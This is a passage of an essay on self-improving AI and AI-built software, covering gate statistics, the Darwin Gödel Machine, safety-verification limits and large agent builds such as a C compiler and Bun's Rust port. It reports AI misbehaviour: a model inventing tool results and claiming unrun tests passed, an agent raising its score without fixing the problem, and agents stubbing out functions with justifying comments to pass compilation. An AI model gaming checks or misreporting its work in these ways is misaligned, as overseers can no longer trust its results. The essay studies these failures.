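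Some failures arose where components connected. In 26 of 58 runs by one system in the larger collection, a content filter at the model's provider blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators attributed most of these failures to another agent.

Wang and colleagues had a separate instance of the language model Claude annotate each run using written instructions, and they report no comparison with human annotators using the same instructions. The collection's existing human labels offer a partial check. In 59 per cent of 88 runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the step that people had called decisive. The two labels are defined somewhat differently, so a perfect match was unlikely. The count of blocked requests is more reliable because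 it comes from a simple text search.

The selection of runs matters more, because all 95 had failed. A run in which an agent noticed contrary evidence and corrected itself would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The figures therefore do not measure how often agents repair their errors overall, but they do give a rough upper limit on how much better use of existing evidence could achieve. If agents had acted successfully on that evidence in all 68 runs, the number of failures would have fallen to 28 per cent of the original. At a constant failure rate, that would make the longest feasible task about 3.6 times as long. The real gain would be smaller, because at least 26 of the runs contained a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

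## Improvement selected by measurement instead of proof

A self-improving system can make errors and still get better, as long as its builders or an automatic check keep the better versions often enough. Nearly all progress in learned systems has come this way, without proof that any particular change was correct.

Training a neural network relies on measurement instead of proof at each small step. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Because the batch is only a sample, the step can make the network worse on the rest. The network still improves over many thousands of steps because on average they reduce the error across all the examples.

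A network could reach a low error on its training examples by memorising them, so developers measure its performance on examples they set aside before training. As with tests of ordinary software, the results apply to future use only if future inputs resemble the examples tested.

### How many tasks it takes to detect an improvement

Luck affects any measured score. If a system succeeds on a fraction p of all tasks of some kind, its score on n random tasks typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 100, that is five percentage points, so a test of this size cannot reliably distinguish a 50 per cent success rate from a 52 per cent one.

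Researchers usually want at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. If the two versions have success rates p₁ and p₂, each must attempt about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

tasks, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two requirements. Telling 52 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 9,800 tasks per version. Telling 51 from 50 takes about 39,000, because halving the difference quadruples the number of tasks. A jump from 20 to 50 per cent, by contrast, shows up with only 36.

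Confirming small improvements one at a time therefore takes many attempts. Testing ten changes separately, each of which raises the success rate by two percentage points, would take about 196,000 attempts in total. If developers made all ten changes together and the success rate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, about 90 tasks per version would be enough to confirm the improvement, but the result wouldn't show which changes had helped.

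Giving both versions the same tasks also reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose the new version succeeds where the old one fails on 6 per cent of tasks, and the reverse happens on 4 per cent. About 1,950 tasks are then enough to detect the two-point difference, because the tasks on which the versions agree no longer add noise.

Picking the best of many versions creates a different problem, because luck can inflate the winning score. If 80 versions all had a true success rate of 30 per cent and each attempted 50 tasks, with independent results, the highest score would be about 46 per cent on average. Testing the winner again on fresh tasks would show that the extra 16 points were luck.

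### Progress through an unreliable gate

Even a gate that often makes mistakes can produce steady progress. Suppose 10 per cent of proposed changes make a system better by one unit and the other 90 per cent make it worse by one unit. The gate accepts 80 per cent of the good changes and 5 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 80 good changes and 45 bad ones. The system gains 35 units, or an average of 0.035 per proposal, even though 36 per cent of the accepted changes are harmful.

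If g is the share of proposals that are good, t the share of good ones that the gate accepts and f the share of bad ones that it accepts, the average gain per proposal is

g · t − (1 − g) · f.

If g is 10 per cent and t is 80 per cent, the gain is zero when f is about 8.9 per cent. If the gate accepts a larger share of bad changes than that, the system gets worse.

Progress can also stop because good proposals become rare, which is likely as the easy improvements run out. With the original gate, the gain reaches zero when only about 5.9 per cent of proposals are good. This ceiling is real, but it depends on the proposals and the gate, not on human ability. A stricter gate raises the ceiling. If a change had to pass two of these tests with independent errors, the gate would accept 64 per cent of good changes and 0.25 per cent of bad ones, and progress would continue until only 0.4 per cent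 of proposals were good. Correlated errors would make the second test less useful.

Rare, large losses can outweigh the gains from many small improvements. Suppose one harmful change in a thousand sets the system back L units instead of one, and the gate misses these changes as often as other harmful ones. The system then accepts one of them about every 22,000 proposals and gains about 780 units in between. If L is more than about 780, the system gets worse on average, but its builders may see only progress for a long time, because there is a 64 per cent chance that none of the first 10,000 proposals will cause such a loss.

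Builders who keep earlier versions of a system can go back to one when they discover a change was harmful. That limits the damage done to the system itself, but doesn't undo any accident the system caused in the meantime.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself and replaced the proofs with tests. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the surrounding program that lets it read, write and run code. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can rewrite the surrounding program, including its tools and the way it organises its work. The process starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

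- it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring;
- the parent examines the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code;
- the new agent attempts a set of coding tasks;
- if the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

To save money, the system tests each agent on 10 tasks and gives more only to those that do well enough, up to 60 or 200 tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing Python software. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used for selection and more than doubled on the full benchmark, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The starting agent did about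 equally well on both sets, so the gap between 38 and 30.7 probably arose because the best agent was selected on so few tasks.

Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. The other self-modifications destroyed this most basic ability, but the system improved anyway. According to the 2017 blog post, an AI that skipped the proof would eventually destroy itself with an error. In this design, such an error wastes one round, because the parent is still in the archive.

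The archive also helped the system escape local maxima. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower on SWE-bench than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues had the system always build on the highest-scoring agent, it reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench and 30 per cent on the Polyglot subset. When it always built on the most recent agent that could still edit code, it reached 23 per cent on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot.

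In another variant, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so gains in coding ability didn't help produce later gains. It reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench and 28 per cent on Polyglot. The Polyglot gap between this variant and the full system is only five tasks out of 50, but three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gap. This is modest evidence that self-improvement can build on itself, at least over 80 rounds.

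Some of the gains carried over to other conditions. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5 per cent there with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent. It also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the starting agent on that benchmark by only 1.3 and 1.2 points when tested with two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but by the formula above, it would take more than 20,000 tasks per version to distinguish differences that small from luck.

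A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The system could not retrain its language model or change the rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving in a longer run.

### Its successors

One of the fixed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine was the procedure, written by people, that turns test records into a proposal for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that procedure too. Over five runs, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the earlier system's.

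The new system also worked outside programming. In one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, its score on unseen papers rose from zero to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a human-designed reviewing program. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave answers in an unreadable format, and a coin toss would score about 50 per cent, so the rise from zero overstates the improvement. In another task, writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

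When the researchers prevented agents from changing the improvement procedure, the median scores were zero for paper review and 0.213 for the robot. But once people had adapted the older system to each task by hand, it scored 59 per cent and 0.348, nearly as well as the new one, and the differences were not statistically significant. So the new system had automated some work that people would otherwise have done. Its creators say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

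The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other systems of this kind. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how productive its descendants are as a group, because a low-scoring agent may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same kind of selection to programs that solve a particular problem. It keeps a population of candidate programs, and language models write altered versions of the better ones. The user typically supplies the evaluator that scores each new program (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to software for computing on encrypted data, where only correct, high-scoring programs return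 to the population. As with a proof checker, the language model can be unreliable as long as the evaluator identifies its occasional good programs.

According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve's uses include scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in neural networks. AlphaEvolve can therefore contribute to the next generation of AI without rewriting itself. The method doesn't seem to depend on one company's models, since a similar open-source system, presented in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

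The difficult part may be deciding what to measure. Automatic selection saved experts using AlphaEvolve from writing the programs, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that they worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions.

### Whether human tests limit machines to human ability

Arbon expected selection to stop near human level because people set the standard, and because he thought it takes intelligence to recognise intelligence. But for many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. About a hundred years later, Leonhard Euler found that it equals 641 times 6,700,417, which a schoolchild can confirm by multiplication.

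Similarly, programs that learned by playing against themselves became superhuman at chess and Go, as Zhang and colleagues note. The rules determine who wins, so the people who wrote them don't need to play well. The test also gets harder as the program improves, because it plays against a copy of itself. Arbon objected that the design of a simulated world determines what evolves in it. A program selected for winning at Go does become good only at Go, but this limits the range of its abilities, not their level.

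Arbon's argument is stronger when human judgement is the only available standard. Suppose people have written an answer key in which 5 per cent of the answers are wrong. A system that is always right will score 95 per cent, while one that reproduces the mistakes will score 100 per cent, so a gate that relies on the key will select the worse system. The paper-review task in *Hyperagents* has this weakness because, as the paper acknowledges, it measures agreement with the conferences' decisions and not the quality of the reviews. A system that judged papers better than the conferences did would therefore lose marks.

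Even then, the limit may be higher than any one person's ability, since a majority vote among graders with independent errors is more reliable than a single grader. Much of AI development also has standards that don't depend on expert judgement. A clock can measure whether a program runs faster, and held-out text contains the right answers for a model that predicts the next word, even if no person could predict them as well as the model.

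### What better search cannot change

A checker that recognises superhuman answers can still limit progress if it never changes. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes finding acceptable answers faster from widening the set of tasks that have an acceptable answer.

Lu illustrates the difference with very small programs. Each combines eight true-or-false inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one output is left. This takes seven operators, each AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its inputs is true), so there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible programs. The task is to find the program that matches a hidden table of correct outputs, and the checker compares each candidate with the table on all 256 input combinations.

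Trying the programs one after another took an average of 1,094 calls to the checker. In a better method, the checker returned an input on which the failed program was wrong, and the search then skipped every other program that would also be wrong on that input. This took an average of 10.42 calls and never more than 35, although the skipping also required some computation. When run to completion, both methods solved the same 2,187 tasks, and neither could solve any others.

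To show what would widen the set of solvable tasks, Lu considers a rule that allows changes only to the four operators that read the inputs directly and fixes the others as AND. Only 81 tasks are then solvable. One of the excluded tasks is to output "true" if the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. Suppose the first four are true and the last four are false. The output should be "true", but AND, OR and XOR all output "false" when both their inputs are false, so the second half of the program passes "false" to the final AND, which then outputs "false". No search method can solve this task under the rule, but allowing changes to the final operator makes it solvable.

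A self-improving system with a fixed gate and fixed permissions therefore has a ceiling, but it may be far above the system's current level. In the example, better search cut the number of calls about a hundredfold without reaching any new task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gate cannot measure improvement beyond a perfect score on its benchmark, so people or AI systems would have to write harder tests for further progress. Lu's experiment used no neural networks, and Lu states that the structural results do not limit the rate of practical improvement.

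Lu proves that taking a majority vote over independent runs of a noisy checker makes the result more reliable but doesn't change which tasks are solvable.

### A rising score and a worsening system

So far, the gate's errors have been occasional. Moser and colleagues show that a system can get worse in every round while its measured score rises (Proposition 2). Their gate checks the measured score perfectly, but that score counts only tasks that a program solves within a time limit. The true score also counts tasks that it solves later. With six tasks, the sequence looks like this:

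| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the program faster on one task but makes it fail on another. The gate detects the gain but not the loss, because the program was already too slow on the second task to get any credit for it. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat.

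Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing the system with a longer time limit. In the example, a limit long enough for the slow answers would reveal the decline immediately. In this type of decline, the true score can never fall below the measured score, because every task that counts towards the measured score also counts towards the true one. Once the two meet at 3, the measured score can rise only if the true score rises too. This lower limit doesn't hold if the test gives credit for wrong answers.

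### Safety over an unlimited number of rounds

For most errors, the balance of gains and losses is what matters. For a change that could cause a catastrophe, builders may want a good chance of never accepting one at all. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, formulates this as two conditions on a gate. Let fₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change in round n, and tₙ the probability that it accepts a safe and useful one. The conditions are:

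- f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … is finite;
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite.

If the gate accepts 5 per cent of unsafe changes in every round, the first sum grows without limit, and a system that keeps receiving unsafe proposals will almost certainly accept one eventually. If fₙ starts below 1 and falls as 1/n², the sum stays finite and the system has a chance of never accepting an unsafe change. The second condition rules out a gate that stays safe by accepting almost nothing.

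Scrivens proves that a gate cannot meet both conditions if it relies on statistical signs of danger, safe and unsafe changes overlap in those signs, and fₙ falls as 1/nᵖ with p > 1 (for example, 1/n²). A threshold strict enough to exclude nearly all unsafe changes also excludes nearly all safe ones. The gate can meet both conditions for some fₙ whose sums converge more slowly, but it accepts very few safe changes over any realistic number of rounds.

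Suppose the gate gives each change a safety score, the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width, and the average safe change scores one standard deviation higher than the average unsafe one. The builders allow one expected false acceptance in a million rounds. The threshold must then be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change, which is 3.75 above the average safe one. Only about 87 in a million safe changes score that high. Scrivens compares this with a gate that accepts no unsafe changes and half of all safe ones, or 500,000 in a million.

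The result depends heavily on how far apart the two curves are. If they are three standard deviations apart, the gate would accept about 40,000 of every million safe changes, and at five it would accept about 600,000. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 for three physical control systems. At separations that small, the gate could hardly distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones.

More testing can move the curves apart when the danger shows up in ordinary tests. For example, with about 28,000 tasks per version, less than three times the 9,800 in the earlier calculation, a gate could accept half of all changes that raise a success rate from 50 to 52 per cent and only one in a million changes that have no effect. But more testing doesn't work for failures so rare that the tests hardly ever trigger them, so Scrivens's limit matters most for rare and catastrophic failures.

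A gate can avoid the limit by proving that changes are safe. Scrivens's example starts with a version known to be safe by a margin m. If changing the weights by a distance d can alter the relevant behaviour by at most L · d, every version closer than m/L to the original is also safe, so the gate only has to measure the distance. But a small region around one version may not contain much improvement, so the builders would have to verify new starting points as they went along.

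Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable weights. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes inside the region were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it, which the gate would have rejected. Because Scrivens estimated L rather than proving it, the 50 safe samples show only that fewer than about 6 per cent of changes inside the region are unsafe.

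### Systems that game their tests

The calculations with fixed acceptance rates assume that bad changes pass the gate by luck. A system that receives feedback from the gate can also learn what passes. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines aim at it. In the model of the unreliable gate, f then rises over time. If it rises from 5 per cent to more than 8.9 per cent, a system that had been improving starts to decline, even though it accepts more changes than before.

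This has happened in experiments. Moser and colleagues cite work from 2022 by Alexander Pan and others, in which optimising a proxy reward harder made true performance worse, although both had risen together at first. Zhang and colleagues found an example in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool, with invented results, instead of using the tool. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers scored new agents on how well they prevented this, partly by looking for signs of it in the agents' logs. Some agents solved the problem, but the researchers also describe one that raised its score without solving it.

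Such cases show that measured progress can be false, but not how common this is. The Darwin Gödel Machine also scored better on a benchmark that wasn't used to select it, which is evidence that most of its improvement on SWE-bench was real. An agent that had only learned the peculiarities of one test would have been unlikely to do better on another.

Fresh tests are the most direct defence, and Lu includes them in a sufficient method for choosing successors, along with an allowance for differences between the tests and actual use. Detecting small improvements takes many tasks. Giving 80 candidates 9,800 new tasks each would require 784,000 tasks, all with answers that someone had checked. Builders can use fewer fresh tasks by narrowing down the candidates with old ones and saving the fresh ones for the finalists. The *Hyperagents* experiments similarly used separate test tasks that played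 no part in selection. They also prevented the agents from changing the evaluation procedure, since an agent that can edit its own test may raise its score that way instead of improving.

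## What happens when AI agents build and extend large programs

If errors build up as programmers join more parts together, programs written by AI agents should get harder to work on as they grow, and should become unworkable beyond some size. Since early 2026, engineers have published detailed accounts of a few large builds, so we can compare this prediction with what happened. Anthropic employees wrote the two fullest accounts and used the company's own Claude models, but both accounts describe failures as well as successes.

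### A C compiler by sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. In two weeks they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as widely used programs such as the database PostgreSQL.

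No person or program directed the agents. Each one chose a problem, claimed it by writing a short file, and merged its solution into the shared code. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He warns that they have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. He collected test suites for compilers, wrote scripts that tried to build real programs, and added new tests when he noticed new kinds of mistakes.

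Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the test suite, the agents moved on to real programs. If each file had a 1 per cent chance of failing, a program of a thousand files would almost never compile correctly unless someone fixed the bugs. But a compiler bug usually produces the same failure every time, so the agents could find and fix it.

The Linux kernel was harder because it works only if all of its files do. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that used GCC, an established C compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for a randomly chosen remainder. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files that GCC hadn't compiled, and the agents could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let the agents work on different bugs. Some pairs of files worked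 separately but failed together, so the agents needed another search method to find those pairs.

The finished compiler couldn't build every program, and the programs it did build ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. On one family of processors, the code that starts Linux must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC to compile that part.

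Near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up a stricter check that ran the tests on each change. He still could not fix several of the compiler's weaknesses, although he "tried (hard!)", and he reports that new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

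A simple calculation shows how a program can become unworkable in this way. Suppose that each change breaks b other things on average, and that each repair is itself a change that breaks b things. One new feature then requires

1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b)

changes in total. That is two changes at b = 0.5 and ten at b = 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the repairs never end.

This result is different if a gate rejects every harmful change. If an attempt at a feature breaks something with probability b, and the agent tries again until an attempt breaks nothing, it needs 1/(1 − b) attempts on average, which is finite whenever b is below 1. With good tests, breakage can therefore slow the agent's progress without capping it, provided that the tests detect the damage and the agent is capable of a successful attempt. Opus 4.6 may not have been capable of one for the Linux start-up code.

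The value of b depends on who does the work as well as on the program. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 got as far as the Linux kernel before it stalled, so the size at which this project became unworkable depended on the model.

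Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to a summary on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026). Lattner expects AI to automate much of the work of implementing and translating software, which would make design and long-term maintenance more important.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The second build was a port, a translation of an existing program into another programming language. The program, Bun, runs and packages software written in JavaScript, and its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), explains how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from Zig to Rust.

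The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because they had released it twice, too early or never. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would use memory after releasing it. The port proceeded as follows:

- Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common patterns, and agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of data;
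- after a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448, with two other agents reviewing each translation;
- agents fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported;
- agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the code until every test passed on all six supported platforms.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

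Sumner says that none of the code worked when the agents first translated it. This was an extreme case of joining untested parts, but the agents still got it working within days. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On Linux, the final version passed 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million separate checks. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

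The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code scheduled a library call to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The Rust compiler had accepted this, but a reviewer noticed that the library would later use the freed memory. The reviewers were copies of the same model as the translators, so they may have made some of the same errors. The compiler and the test suite provided checks that didn't depend on the model.

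When Sumner asked the agents to make everything compile, some got around the check by replacing faulty functions with stubs, which compile but do none of the work, and added long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The tests would probably have exposed many of the stubs later, since a function that does nothing rarely gives the right answer.

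### Defects after the port

A regression is a fault in something that used to work. By 8 July 2026, almost two months after the port, Sumner knew of 19 regressions that the port had introduced, or one per 28,000 lines of the original, and his team had fixed them all. The count leaves out faults in Bun that the port inherited and those that nobody had found yet.

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust removes a certain kind of check, along with any code inside it, from the version of a program that users receive. The agents had put the step that registers a file inside such a check, so the file was registered in the developers' version but not the users'. Another regression came from a temporary value of 64 that an agent had written in place of the original 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names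 Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

The port also removed faults. In one of Sumner's tests, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory after packaging the same project 2,000 times, and the new one used 609. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, found a similar improvement in *We put Bun's Rust rewrite in production on Prisma Compute*. Its test script passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds on the old version, but peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Prisma also reports that a fault that had blocked database connections after a restart no longer occurred.

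On 17 June, Anthropic began shipping the port inside Claude Code, its programming tool. Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic was using the port.

Bun 1.4.0, the first stable version of Bun in Rust, was announced on 20 August (Bun, 2026). The release notes for version 1.4.1, dated 4 September, list fixes for 202 issues, including at least 14 described as regressions in 1.4.0. One made Bun abandon some web requests too early, and another prevented some Mac users from reaching addresses on private networks. The port may not have caused these regressions, because 1.4.0 also contained many new features and fixes for more than 2,900 issues. The notes don't identify which change caused each regression.

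Version 1.4.2 followed a day later and fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. Two new faults for 202 resolved issues would put b at about 0.01, far below the level at which repairs never end. One day is too short to find most new faults, so the true figure is probably higher. But the team was still adding large features, such as support for a newer version of HTTP in Bun's server, so the program had evidently not become unworkable.

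### Programs without an existing test suite

Ports and compilers are unusually easy to check. Bun's developers had spent years writing tests, and the old program's behavior defined what the new one should do. The agents that wrote the compiler could use test suites for C and compare their work with GCC. For a new product, someone first has to decide what it should do, and the tests cover only the cases that person thought of.

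*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under conditions closer to these. It has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage and then has to extend its own code at each later one. In one problem, the program first searches files written in Python, and later stages add other languages and more complicated searches. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program has to rewrite much of it later.

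The instructions describe only how the program should behave from the outside, so the agent has to design the inside itself. It never sees the tests or their results, and it starts each stage with the existing code but no memory of the earlier work. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. No model passed every test at every stage of any problem.

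GPT 5.5 did best overall. Its program passed the core tests, which cover behaviour the instructions explicitly mention or show, at 66.8 per cent of stages. It passed all the tests of the current stage at 28.1 per cent, and all the tests of the current and earlier stages at 14.8 per cent. So even when the main features worked, the program usually failed on some less obvious case.

These scores are strict because a single failed test fails the whole stage. An old mistake can also cause failures at every later stage, because the agent never learns about it. In the model of errors across generations, this means the removal rate is close to zero. By contrast, Bun's agents received test results throughout, and its users report faults. SlopCodeBench therefore shows how quickly errors accumulate without feedback, but most companies develop software with feedback.

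Tests can also miss problems that matter to the people who maintain a program. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review patches that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. The patches came from agents of 2024 and 2025, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to the reviews, so the result applies only to first drafts. Even so, a benchmark score based on tests alone overstates how much of an agent's work a project could use immediately.

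### Code that gets harder to change

A program can pass all its tests and still be a poor basis for further work. Orlanski and colleagues measured two signs of this. The first, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The second, erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity is in a few complicated functions, the named pieces into which programmers divide code. They calculate a "mass" for each function:

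mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is roughly the number of branches in the function plus one. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines has a mass of 120. Ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each also have a total mass of 120. A program that consists of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

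Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the agents' attempts, and verbosity during 75.5 per cent. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options and never moved the shared code into a separate function.

The table gives results for two families of models, from older to newer within each family. The first three columns of figures show the share of stages at which the program passed the relevant tests. The last row gives averages for 473 open-source Python projects, which Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison.

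| Model | All tests so far | All tests of the stage | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
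| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Open-source projects | – | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The newer GPT models wrote tidier code than the older ones, but the newer Claude models did not. So more capable models don't always write code that is easier to maintain, although AI developers can evidently improve maintainability too. The benchmark did not include Claude Fable 5, the model used for the Bun port.

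Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' programs as in the open-source projects, and verbosity more than six times as fast. This comparison is less reliable than the averages. They measured change in the agents' programs from one stage to the next, and each stage adds a substantial feature to a small program. They measured change in the open-source projects between saved versions picked at random from each project's history. Many of those projects are large, so one new feature hardly affects their averages. Erosion also rose in 53 per cent of the open-source projects.

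Instructions greatly improved the agents' code. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the open-source projects, and verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. In most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage, but it started out much better. With GPT 5.4, the same instructions produced code that improved between the first and last stages.

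The tidier code did not pass more tests. With these instructions, GPT 5.5's code passed every test so far at 9.2 per cent of stages, down from 14.8 per cent without them. The gap is 11 stages out of 196, and if the stages were independent, chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in eleven. Of the other two models given the instructions, one dropped by 1.5 percentage points and the other did not change. These projects lasted only a handful of stages, and any benefit might appear only in longer ones, where developers have to return to the same code many times.

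### Whether untidy code slows the work down

The slowdown claim needs evidence that each new feature takes more effort than the last. In SlopCodeBench, the last stage cost 2.2 times as much as the first on average, and programs passed the core tests at 35.5 per cent of last stages, down from 64.6 per cent of first stages. If an agent could repeat a failed stage at the same cost until it passed those tests, each success would cost about four times as much at the last stage as at the first.

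Untidy code is only one possible reason, because a larger program takes longer to read even if it is well written, and the later stages may require harder features. An experiment could separate these causes by giving some agents a clean program at the start of a late stage and others the code that an agent had left behind. Orlanski and colleagues had each agent continue from its own code throughout because they wanted to see the consequences of its early decisions. They cite another benchmark, EvoClaw, which linked 98 development steps in this way. Its pass rates fell from 80 to 38 per cent.

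Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with similar projects from the same period that had not. The adopters wrote code much faster at first, but the gain was temporary. The complexity of their code and the number of warnings from automatic code checkers rose and stayed higher. The statistical analysis suggests this build-up was a major reason the projects slowed down again.

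This is the most direct evidence that poor code can use up the time AI saves. But the projects adopted Cursor in 2024 and early 2025, when its models were much weaker than those in SlopCodeBench, and enthusiasm for a new tool may explain part of the early burst. The projects lost the speed they had gained, but development continued. Developers can also spend some of the time they save on cleaning up the code. Carlini had one of his 16 agents merge duplicated code and another criticise the compiler's design, and Sumner ran several rounds of clean-up before he merged the port.

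## Whether checking sets the pace of AI progress

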